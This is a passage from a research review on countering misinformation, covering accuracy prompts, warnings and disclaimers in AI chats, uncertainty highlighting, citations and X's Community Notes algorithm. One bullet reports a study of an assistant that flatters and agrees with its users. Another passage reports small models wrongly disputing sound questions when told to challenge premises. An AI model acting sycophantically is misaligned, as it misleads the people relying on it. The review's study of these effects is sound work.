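The researchers did not know which 7.5% of the treatment group had seen the inoculation video, so they had to compare the whole groups. Suppose the video made its viewers share 6% fewer unreliable links, about as large an effect as the accuracy prompts had on Twitter users who saw them. Averaged over the whole group, the fall would be 0.075 × 6% = 0.45%. Detecting an effect 13.3 times smaller with the same confidence takes about 13.3², or nearly 180, times as many people. Even a sample of almost a million can therefore be too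 small to detect an effect that matters to the people who saw the video. Some users in the control group may also have seen it, which would shrink the difference further.

The choice of users may also have hidden an effect. The researchers picked followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, but people who follow such an account don't necessarily share its claims. A reminder can't reduce the sharing of falsehoods among people who weren't going to share any, as Lin and Pennycook found with less active users.

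The result is therefore weak evidence that inoculation fails to change sharing, but it also doesn't support the view that success in surveys carries over to a platform. Roozenbeek and colleagues say they cannot conclude that there was no effect, but they doubt that a short video could produce a large change. To benefit, someone must watch and absorb the video, then come across a falsehood before the lesson fades, and it must be one they would otherwise have shared without strong political motives. Few people are likely to meet all these conditions.

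They also found that their results depended on the time period they examined. Comparisons over several days, 12 hours or one hour gave different and sometimes opposite results, even though almost nobody had seen the video. They therefore object to studies that choose a short period without explaining in advance why the effect should last that long. Lin and Pennycook's main Facebook result, which covers one hour, is open to this criticism, though they also reported finding no effect over three weeks.

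### Changing whom people follow

If reminders and lessons fade, persuading people to follow a reliable account might work better, because its posts would keep appearing in their feeds. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on X users who followed prominent spreaders of health misinformation. Adverts invited them to follow either the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. Half of the adverts simply promised health information, and the others urged people to "break the bubble" and explore something new.

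The adverts reached 28,582 people, and 1.04% clicked. The advert that combined the bubble message with the CDC had the highest click rate, 1.56%. The researchers could count new followers only for Those Nerdy Girls, because X had restricted access to its data and the CDC declined to share its follower list. The two adverts for Those Nerdy Girls cost about $490, reached 14,471 people and brought in three followers.

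This is strong evidence against using such adverts, which would be expensive even if several times as many people responded. It is weaker evidence that people refuse to follow better sources, because many users ignore adverts on any subject. Kurek and colleagues did not test whether people would respond to a recommendation from the platform or from someone they trust. They also did not measure whether new followers saw or believed fewer false claims.

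### Sharing and believing

The field trials of accuracy prompts measured sharing and did not test whether people's beliefs became more accurate. *Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents judge websites, suggests that a prompt can affect sharing without making beliefs more accurate. Older adolescents who saw an accuracy prompt were less willing to share inaccurate websites and more willing to share accurate ones, but the prompt did not change which sources they trusted.

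This fits the inattention account, in which a reminder helps people act on a judgement they could already make. Someone who asks an AI assistant a question often doesn't know the answer, so they have less knowledge to apply when reminded. The measured benefit of accuracy prompts is also mainly on decisions about what to share, and people can read and believe an assistant's answer without deciding whether to share it.

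## Warnings and checks inside a chat

Users can make a mistake by relying on a false answer from an assistant or by rejecting a true one. A warning that makes them suspicious of everything will lead them to reject more true answers as well as more false ones. Instead of warning users, a company can instruct the model to check its own answer.

### When a warning stops being worthwhile

Suppose people accept 90% of an assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A warning halves acceptance of wrong answers, to 30%, but also lowers acceptance of right ones to 80%. If e is the proportion of answers that are wrong, the warning prevents 0.30e wrong acceptances per answer and loses 0.10(1 − e) right ones. If both count equally, it breaks even when

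0.30e = 0.10(1 − e),

which gives e = 0.25. The warning helps only if more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 answers include 100 wrong ones and 900 right ones, so the warning would stop people accepting 30 wrong answers and 90 right ones.

Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one rarely do equal harm. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the break-even error rate falls to 10%, and if it does ten times as much, the rate falls to about 3%. The same warning could therefore be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for film trivia. A warning also becomes harder to justify as assistants get more accurate.

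### Standing disclaimers

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a randomised trial of the standard warning under ChatGPT's answers. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Only one of the two groups saw a prominent warning with the feedback. The warning did not change how often students took the advice, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

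Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, could measure that because they controlled which advice was right. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, half the advice was wrong. Adding a sentence that told people to verify the advice cut acceptance of wrong LSAT advice by 12 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right advice. This improvement did not appear on the jar task, and final accuracy did not change significantly on either task. Participants saw the sentence only four times in about ten minutes, so the result applies to a warning that was still new to them.

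Other experiments found that warnings changed people's opinion of AI more than their use of it:

- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chat with an assistant that tended to agree with and flatter its users. Among 2,610 people, banners that described this tendency made the assistant seem less objective but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A banner that only disclosed that it was an AI changed neither.
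- *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compared a short disclaimer on a misleading AI-written article with an explanation of why AI text can mislead. Blanchard and colleagues report that such measures made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of the specific false information.
- *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which researchers told people to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. Performance improved in only one of them.

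One likely reason is that general warnings tell people little they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of people shown no AI label still knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive. Blanchard and colleagues likewise find more promise in descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail. These descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task, but few studies have tested them.

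Disclaimers have nearly disappeared from AI models' medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. It is uncertain whether this made users less careful. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 medical chats, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they said they would seek a second opinion. The chats also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

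### Confidence scores and highlighted words

A warning that appears only where the model is unsure should lead people to reject fewer correct answers than one that appears everywhere. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model was less sure of. Everyone could open links or search the web.

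Bo and colleagues also tested highlighted words, along with advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people followed right and wrong advice in each experiment. For the LSAT questions, it counts only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

| Experiment | What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
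| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| | Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| | Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, medical | Plain advice | 83% | 52% |
| | Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| | Score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| | Highlighted words | 89% | 57% |

Highlighting lowered reliance on the LSAT advice and raised it on the medical advice. Within each experiment, it moved reliance on right and wrong advice in the same direction. Accuracy in the medical experiment was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

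If the LSAT figures are accurate, highlighting reduced acceptance of right advice by 14 percentage points and of wrong advice by 18. It would break even only if about 44% (14 / (14 + 18)) of the advice that contradicted people's first answers were wrong. For leaving the answer unstated, the break-even share is about 30%. Both shares are probably too low, since someone who rejects wrong advice may keep a wrong answer of their own. The drops in acceptance of right advice could also be due to chance.

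*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern with advice that was right 75% of the time. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Overall, people overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right only about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

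Highlighting based on word probabilities can also mislead, because a word may have low probability only because the same fact could be phrased in other ways, while a false statement may have high probability. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. It also notes that methods that compare several answers from the same model miss errors the model repeats every time.

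The step-by-step scores had a different drawback. People who saw them opened links on 32% of the medical questions, compared with 56% for plain answers, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability for themselves, but the diagram did not make their answers more accurate. Uncertainty written into the text also has to come early enough for people to read it. In the NPR test, Meta AI's caveat didn't appear until the sixth paragraph.

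### Citations that few people open

Links let a reader check an answer, but they also make it look trustworthy to people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI summaries from Google to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans and randomly varied the design. Adding references raised trust in the summaries and willingness to share them. The increase was the same when the references were broken, irrelevant or invented. Highlighting lowered trust, whether it marked high or low confidence. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer.

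In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people checked the citations 9.77% of the time. Those who checked trusted the answers less, and when the citations were random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This suggests that checking removes the unearned trust random citations create, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

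People opened links far more often in the medical experiment, probably because the questions were hard and the search tools were prominent. Citations can therefore work as a check when a task pushes people to use them. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers by making them easier to verify, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), however, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

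### Answering before the assistant does

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance, and it is the closest equivalent in a chat to a confirmation screen. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research on one-off decisions, in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

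The recent experiments don't settle whether answering first helps, because neither the study by Bo and colleagues nor the one with medical students had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. Answering first is not enough by itself, since people in the LSAT task still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it contradicted their first answer.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier work, the forcing functions that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. In an ordinary chat, a bigger obstacle than frustration may be that people have no initial answer to commit to. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before consulting an assistant, but someone asking whether a petition in Taiwan is real can only guess.

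### Warnings in everyday use

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to evidence from deployed assistants. It followed 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks. The researchers built a browser extension that sent each answer to another company's model, which checked for problems such as overconfidence and possibly made-up claims. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second, it showed a coloured label under each answer and marked the problem passages.

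Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. They questioned, checked or challenged the answer after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That trust is risky because the detector agreed with the researchers' own labels on only 75% of test conversations.

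Every participant moved from hidden to visible warnings at the same point, so there was no control group. Elangovan and colleagues also did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers. Researchers still need a randomised trial that follows users of a working assistant for months and records what they do after right and wrong answers. AI companies could run one, since they can already vary their interfaces and see which links people open.

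The best available evidence on whether chat warnings lose their effect with repetition comes from Facebook's COVID screen, where cancellations fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth viewing. A permanent line of text under a chat doesn't interrupt people or require a click, as that screen did, so people may stop noticing it even sooner.

### Instructions to the model

An instruction to the model can't lose its effect as users get used to it, because they never see it. But the model has to detect when an objection is needed. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models from late 2025 and earlier on 350 quantum computing questions with a false premise, such as the claim that an algorithm solves a whole class of problems when it solves only a few. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the premise 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%, although they answered about 80% of ordinary open-ended questions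 correctly.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often fail to correct a false claim inside a routine request, even when they have the knowledge to recognize it as false. An example is a request to discuss a controversy over GPT-4's release in 2019, when GPT-4 was actually released in 2023. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) finds that models detect when a question lacks information they need, but usually accept an unsupported premise if it lets them produce an answer.

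*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that telling small open models to challenge false premises made them dispute more premises, but no better at telling false premises from sound ones. Without the instruction, a Llama model explicitly disputed none of the false premises. With it, the model disputed 74% of them, but also 57% of sound questions, and wrongly denied, for example, that Neosporin is an antibiotic. A Qwen model given the instruction disputed 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions.

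The break-even calculation applies here too. If disputing a sound question is as bad as letting a false premise pass, the instruction helps the Llama model only when more than 57 / (57 + 74), or about 44%, of questions have a false premise. Using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to choose which questions to challenge lowers this threshold to 25%. With the probe, the model disputed 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. The model can also dispute a false premise without correcting it accurately. An automated check found that only 53% of the Llama model's explicit challenges were right.

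Instructing a model to check its finished answer has produced smaller gains with fewer drawbacks. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models, comparing rereading the whole solution with writing separate questions about individual facts and steps, then answering them without looking at the solution. Models caught 59% of errors with the separate questions and 55% by rereading, with no increase in false alarms, and six of the eight made better corrections. The test used reasoning problems, not news or health claims, and a model that consistently gets a fact wrong will probably confirm the error when it checks from memory.

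None of these tests covers the models behind today's leading assistants. The leading assistants that NPR tested debunked most of the false stories, even though half the questions assumed the story was true, so they may need the instruction less than the small models did.

Users can also ask for a check. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by reviewing the evidence and sources usually gets a better response. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he recommends follow-ups that ask for the evidence on both sides. Willison (2025) describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photograph that Google's AI mode usually identified correctly but sometimes got wrong. When asked for evidence for and against the photograph being real, the assistant began without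 taking a side, then concluded that it was fake.

This is a practitioner's observation rather than a trial result. Assistants can give different answers to the same question, so some wrong answers would improve on a second attempt whatever the user typed. People are also more likely to ask again when an answer looks wrong, so they have few chances to see a right answer become wrong. A fair test would ask the assistant to recheck a random sample of answers and count how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

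## Community notes on posts

A community note corrects a post and cites a source. Users of the platform write the notes and decide which ones appear. Unlike reminders about accuracy, notes can help people who could not have recognised a false claim themselves. Twitter, now X, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021 and began showing notes to the general public in October 2022. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched or tested versions of it.

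### From a draft to a published note

New contributors on X start by rating other people's notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), their score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they can write notes once their score reaches 5. Any user can request a note on a post. If enough people do, X alerts the contributors with the best record of writing helpful notes.

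Only contributors can see a draft note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says the note appears under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. Until then, its status is "needs more ratings".

Contributors can keep rating a note after it appears, so it can later disappear. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on an unsupported story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that posted the story then asked its Telegram channel's 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The appeal may not have caused this, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and one other.

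### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

A simple vote would let whichever camp had more active raters decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm tries to separate a note's appeal to one side from its appeal to everyone. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

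where

- μ is the overall mean, the same for every rating;
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes helpful;
- i_n is the note intercept, which is high for notes that people like whatever their viewpoint;
- f_u × f_n is the rater factor times the note factor, the part of the rating that viewpoint explains.

The software finds the values that best fit the ratings people gave. Two raters who often disagree get factors of opposite sign. A note is published only if its intercept reaches 0.40. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) recalculated the scores from X's public code and data up to June 2026 and found no published note below that threshold.

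As an example, suppose the overall mean is 0.2, the raters are of average generosity (so i_u is zero), and they fall into two camps with factors of +1 and −1.

| | Approvals in the first camp | Approvals in the second camp | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 100 | 1 of 20 | 91 of 120 (76%) |
| Note B | 30 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 56 of 80 (70%) |

To match the ratings of note A, the formula has to give 0.90 in the first camp and 0.05 in the second:

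0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.90

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.05

Adding the two equations and solving gives i_n = 0.275 and f_n = 0.425. The same steps for note B, whose averages are 0.75 and 0.65, give i_n = 0.50 and f_n = 0.05. Note B appears and note A doesn't, although A has more approvals and a higher approval rate. Another thousand raters from the first camp, approving at the same 90%, would not change A's score.

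The real system estimates all the values together and pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. It also runs several versions of the model, four of which determine the status of 89.4% of notes.

The formula doesn't measure truth. Note A could be an accurate correction that one camp dislikes, and note B could be a false one that both camps like. The system is based on the assumption that people who usually disagree are unlikely to approve the same error, and this approach seems to work fairly well for published notes. In a study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes on COVID-19 to be accurate.

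The software also isn't given anyone's political views. It infers whatever division among raters best explains their past ratings. An expert told Meta's Oversight Board that this could in principle be a quarrel over a football star. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 135 million ratings alongside data on political views in 13 countries and found that in practice the algorithm captured the main political divides.

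### Whether readers believe a note

The evidence on belief comes from surveys. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some of them misleading. On the misleading posts, some participants saw a flag that credited the verdict to experts or to other users but gave no explanation, while others saw a note explaining what was wrong. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the flags, and the notes made them better at identifying misleading posts.

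That advantage came mainly from explaining why a post is misleading, not from people trusting a crowd more than experts. It is therefore much stronger evidence for giving such explanations than for having users write them.

A Twitter survey (cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues) found that people were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post when they saw a helpful note. Links to related news articles may be as effective. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which notes reduced belief in positive rumours more than articles did, while articles were better at reducing belief in negative ones.

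Notes have side effects too. According to the review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), they lead people to post more angry and disgusted replies, and some research found that accounts gained followers and likes after receiving a note.

### Fewer reposts after a note

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of spread, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,180 English-language posts on which contributors had proposed notes. They matched posts whose notes appeared with similar posts whose notes never did, using features such as the author's followers and the topic. They then compared how reposting changed in the two groups around the time a note appeared, a method called difference-in-differences. The main comparison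 used 40,900 posts.

Between one and 12 hours after a note appeared, posts received 61.2% fewer reposts than they would have without it. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% by the twelfth. Some growth would be expected if each share that a note prevents also prevents later ones. The 61.2% already includes this effect because the count covers all later reposts of a post, so applying the reshare multiplier to it would count the effect twice.

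The two groups had followed nearly the same trend before the notes appeared, which makes it less likely that the noted posts were fading anyway. X's published ranking code contains no penalty for noted posts, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the fall to readers' behaviour. A ranking system that rewards engagement could still add to the fall by showing a post to fewer people once readers stop sharing it.

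Left-leaning and right-leaning users responded to notes about equally, as did people who had seen a lot of misinformation and people who had seen little. Notes had less effect on posts from verified accounts, posts from accounts with many followers, and posts about politics or health. Reposting fell by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among people who had.

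Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts. They compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared. After the note, reposts were 46.1% lower than in the control and views were 13.5% lower. The effects over a post's whole lifetime were smaller.

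The two estimates for reposts probably differ partly because of timing. Chuai and colleagues followed each post for only 36 hours, which favours notes that appeared early, and both teams found that early notes have a larger effect.

The gap between reposts and views matters more for judging what notes achieve. Views fell much less than reposts, presumably because people also see a post by following its author, through recommendations, or through reposts made before the note. But some of those later viewers see the note, so a view after it appears may do less harm than a view before.

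An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), detected no fall in engagement with misleading posts when X introduced the feature. The later results don't contradict it. In an earlier version of their analysis, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimated that notes cut later reposts by about 25% in the first month after the roll-out and by about 70% after 21 months. A weak early effect on posts that had already done most of their spreading would be hard to see in total engagement.

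### Authors who delete their posts

A note can also lead an author to delete a post. Researchers measure this by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40, the threshold at which a note appears. These posts are probably much alike, so a jump in deletions at the threshold is likely to be an effect of showing the note.

Two teams using this design reported very different effects on deletion. Chuai and colleagues found that a published note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. Gao, Zhang and Rui analysed 264,600 posts and found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a published note, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*.

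Part of the difference arises because a rise in odds is always larger, in percentage terms, than the matching rise in probability. If p is the probability of deletion, the odds are p / (1 − p). In the 2024 version of the study by Chuai and colleagues, users had deleted 9.8% of posts without a published note, so the odds were 0.098 / 0.902, or about 0.109. A 94.3% increase raises the odds to 0.211, which corresponds to a probability of 17.4%, 78% higher than the original 9.8%.

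A 78% rise is still far larger than 32%. From the same starting point, a 32% rise would take the deletion rate from 9.8% to 12.9%, so the two studies imply about eight and about three extra deletions per 100 posts. Chuai and colleagues covered October 2022 to June 2024, while Gao and colleagues covered two periods, one in the summer of 2024 and one in early 2025. Chuai and colleagues also knew whether a post had been deleted by the time they checked but not when, so some users may have deleted their posts before any note appeared. The comparison applies to notes that only just passed or just failed. A note with overwhelming agreement might prompt more deletions.

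Gao and colleagues think authors delete their posts to protect their reputations. Verified users, who have more to lose, were especially quick to do so. "This is about changing incentives," Gao says in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

Deleting a post stops its spread completely, which a note cannot do. But it also removes the note, so people who saw the post earlier lose the chance to see the correction.

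### Notes that arrive late

Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts in total and the note appears after 80% of them. The note can affect only the remaining 2,000. If it cuts those by 61.2%, it prevents

2,000 × 0.612 = 1,224

reposts, or about 12% of the total.

| Share of reposts before the note | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% |

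Most notes on X appear late enough to fall in the lower half of this table. Chuai and colleagues found that the median published note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. The mean was 62.9 hours, because some notes took many days. On average, the posts took 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours.

Chuai and colleagues estimated the total effect by predicting how many reposts each noted post would have had without its note. Notes prevented an average of 14.9% of a post's reposts, with a median of 10.1%. The simple calculation above gives 14.9% if about 76% of reposts came before the note. Noted posts averaged 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, a fall of 19%, which is larger than 14.9% because popular posts lost a somewhat larger share of their reposts.

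The same model predicts that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that took longer than 24 hours to appear had no detectable effect on the total.

The delay is partly due to the bridging rule, because a note has to wait for raters from both sides. Meta ranks notes on recent and fast-spreading posts higher in its contributors' queue to shorten the wait. X now accepts notes drafted by AI, which makes writing them faster but doesn't speed up rating.

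### Posts that never get a note

Most proposed notes never appear. Of the notes that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analysed, 9.4% had the status "helpful", 87.1% needed more ratings, and raters had rejected the rest. On Meta's platforms, the published share was about 6% in September 2025.

These figures overstate the loss, since some unpublished notes are wrong, some duplicate others, and some argue that the post needs no note. It is better to count only the misleading posts for which someone wrote an accurate note. In one study cited by the Oversight Board, 74% of such posts on X did not display the note.

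Notes appear on only some posts, and often late, so their total effect is smaller than either limit alone would make it. In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes appeared on 36,082 of the 237,180 posts, or 15%. If notes prevented 14.9% of the reposts on those posts, and all the posts were equally popular, they prevented a little over 2% of reposts overall. Some of the other posts were accurate, so the figure for misleading posts is probably higher. It would be lower if we could also count the misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note.

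Volunteers' lack of effort explains part of the gap. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) took about 2,250 vaccine-related posts from 18 months of notes data and asked 382 survey participants how hard each claim would be to check. Notes on harder claims were less likely to reach helpful status. The researchers think volunteers skip notes that would take work to assess, since they are free to rate only the easy ones. The evidence on harder claims may also be more ambiguous, which would divide even careful raters. The researchers ran further checks to rule out such explanations, but the data don't record why volunteers chose not to rate a note.

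If they are right, notes go mainly to claims that few people would have believed. Research on vaccine headlines on Facebook suggested that plausible stories can do more damage. A note could in principle deal with such a story better than a fact-checker's strike, because contributors can add missing context to an accurate article, but only if someone reads the article first.

Division among raters is another part of the explanation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all 1.9 million notes with ratings up to March 2025 and concluded that the system's design leaves polarising content short of notes. When one camp likes a correction and the other dislikes it, the formula attributes its support to the factor term, as it did for note A, so the note intercept stays low even if the correction is accurate. Notes about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany were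 less likely to appear than other notes. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) raises the same problem for Meta, which adopted X's open-source algorithm.

At the height of the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in England, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts. One of them received a community note, according to an analysis that the Oversight Board cites.

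If X lowered the threshold for showing notes, more notes would appear sooner. More of them would also be one-sided, and the side they target could lose trust in the system.

Contributors may also become scarcer. Since 2024, 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, and newcomers now leave sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found no clear evidence that having their first note published made people more likely to continue.

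### What corrected users post next

A note that damages an author's reputation might make them more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11.9 million posts from 19,854 accounts on X. The researchers followed each account for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of its posts, and compared it with accounts whose posts had notes that stayed hidden. They used a GPT model to judge which posts were misleading.

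A first note had no detectable overall effect on the number of posts. The estimated change was −0.1%, with a margin from −2.7% to +2.6%, so any average change in activity was small. The number of misleading posts didn't change significantly either.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material reacted differently. After a note, they posted 10.2% more than comparable accounts did, and weaker evidence suggests they also published 8.3% more misleading posts. These results do not support the hope that notes reform the worst offenders, though subgroup results often shrink in replications, and a model will make some errors in classifying posts as misleading.

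The null result is consistent with the deletion studies, because an author can delete one embarrassing post without changing how they choose the next. It is also similar to the result for penalized Facebook groups, which posted about as much low-credibility material after the penalty as before.

A public note may be a better way to correct someone than a personal reply. *Individual Misinformation Tagging Reinforces Echo Chambers; Collective Tagging Does Not* found that Twitter users who received replies with links to fact-checking sites retreated into a narrower range of topics and politics, while those who received community notes did not.

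### Notes and professional fact-checks

Meta uses community notes in the United States and professional fact-checkers elsewhere. The two systems' rules also differ in ways largely unrelated to who writes the correction.

| | Professional fact-check | Community note |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A partner organisation | Contributors who usually disagree |
| What it can cover | Checkable claims, but not opinion or politicians' speech | Most public posts, including opinion and politicians' posts, but not adverts |
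| Effect on reach | Lower distribution for false, altered or partly false posts | None |
| Strikes against the account | Possible | None |
| What the author can do | Appeal | Ask for more contributors to rate the note |

The argument that notes are freer rests mainly on the middle rows, since nobody removes or hides the post and critics answer it with more speech. Supporters also argue that notes are more legitimate, pointing to surveys cited by Chuai and colleagues in which half of US adults and 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased. Requiring both sides to approve a note is one way to address that suspicion. The experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues suggests, though, that fact-checkers could gain much of the same trust by putting a short explanation on the post.

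No trial has directly compared the two systems, but Chuai and colleagues set their results beside Meta's figures for a rough comparison. Meta's internal data suggested that labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%, compared with 14.9% for notes. For fact-checked posts that it both labelled and downranked, Meta reported about 80% less sharing afterwards, compared with 61.2% for notes. The posts and methods differ, and Meta's figures are self-reported, but it makes sense that a good explanation would reduce sharing more than a bare label, and that downranking would reduce it further.

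Independent evidence also shows that professional fact-checks reduce the spread of false stories. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* used 18 months of records from the news agency AFP, a partner in Facebook's fact-checking programme. AFP journalists proposed stories at daily editorial meetings, then checked some and left similar ones unchecked. The false stories they checked circulated less afterwards than the similar ones they left unchecked.

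Community notes also depend on professional fact-checkers, whom they might replace. Fact-checking organisations are among the most-cited sources in published notes on X. According to media reports, Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 with less funding. If fact-checkers publish less, contributors will have fewer sources to link to, especially in countries with few independent news outlets.

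### The Oversight Board's opinion

Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expands Community Notes beyond the United States. In its March 2026 response, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board found that notes could strengthen free expression if they were numerous, quick and hard to manipulate. But it had "serious doubts" that they could deal with harmful misinformation, given the delays, how few notes appear and their reliance on other people's reporting.

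The Board advised Meta not to introduce community notes, at least at first, in countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, a history of large disinformation networks, an ongoing conflict or crisis, or persistent barriers to internet access. In other countries, it urged Meta to be cautious before elections and to delay notes where it can't yet handle the local languages. It also said Meta should give more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent.

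The algorithm itself can cause one of those harms. Two large groups that disagree about nearly everything may still share a prejudice against a minority. If both approve a misleading note about that minority, the formula gives it a high note intercept, as it would an accurate correction. The Board had only limited evidence of this, from groups in South Asia, but thought it plausible enough for Meta to investigate.

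Manipulation is another risk. The Board cites research in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress notes of their choosing. Meta said it had not detected any such campaign. Meta locks a note's status two weeks after publication, which leaves time for an appeal like the one on Telegram.

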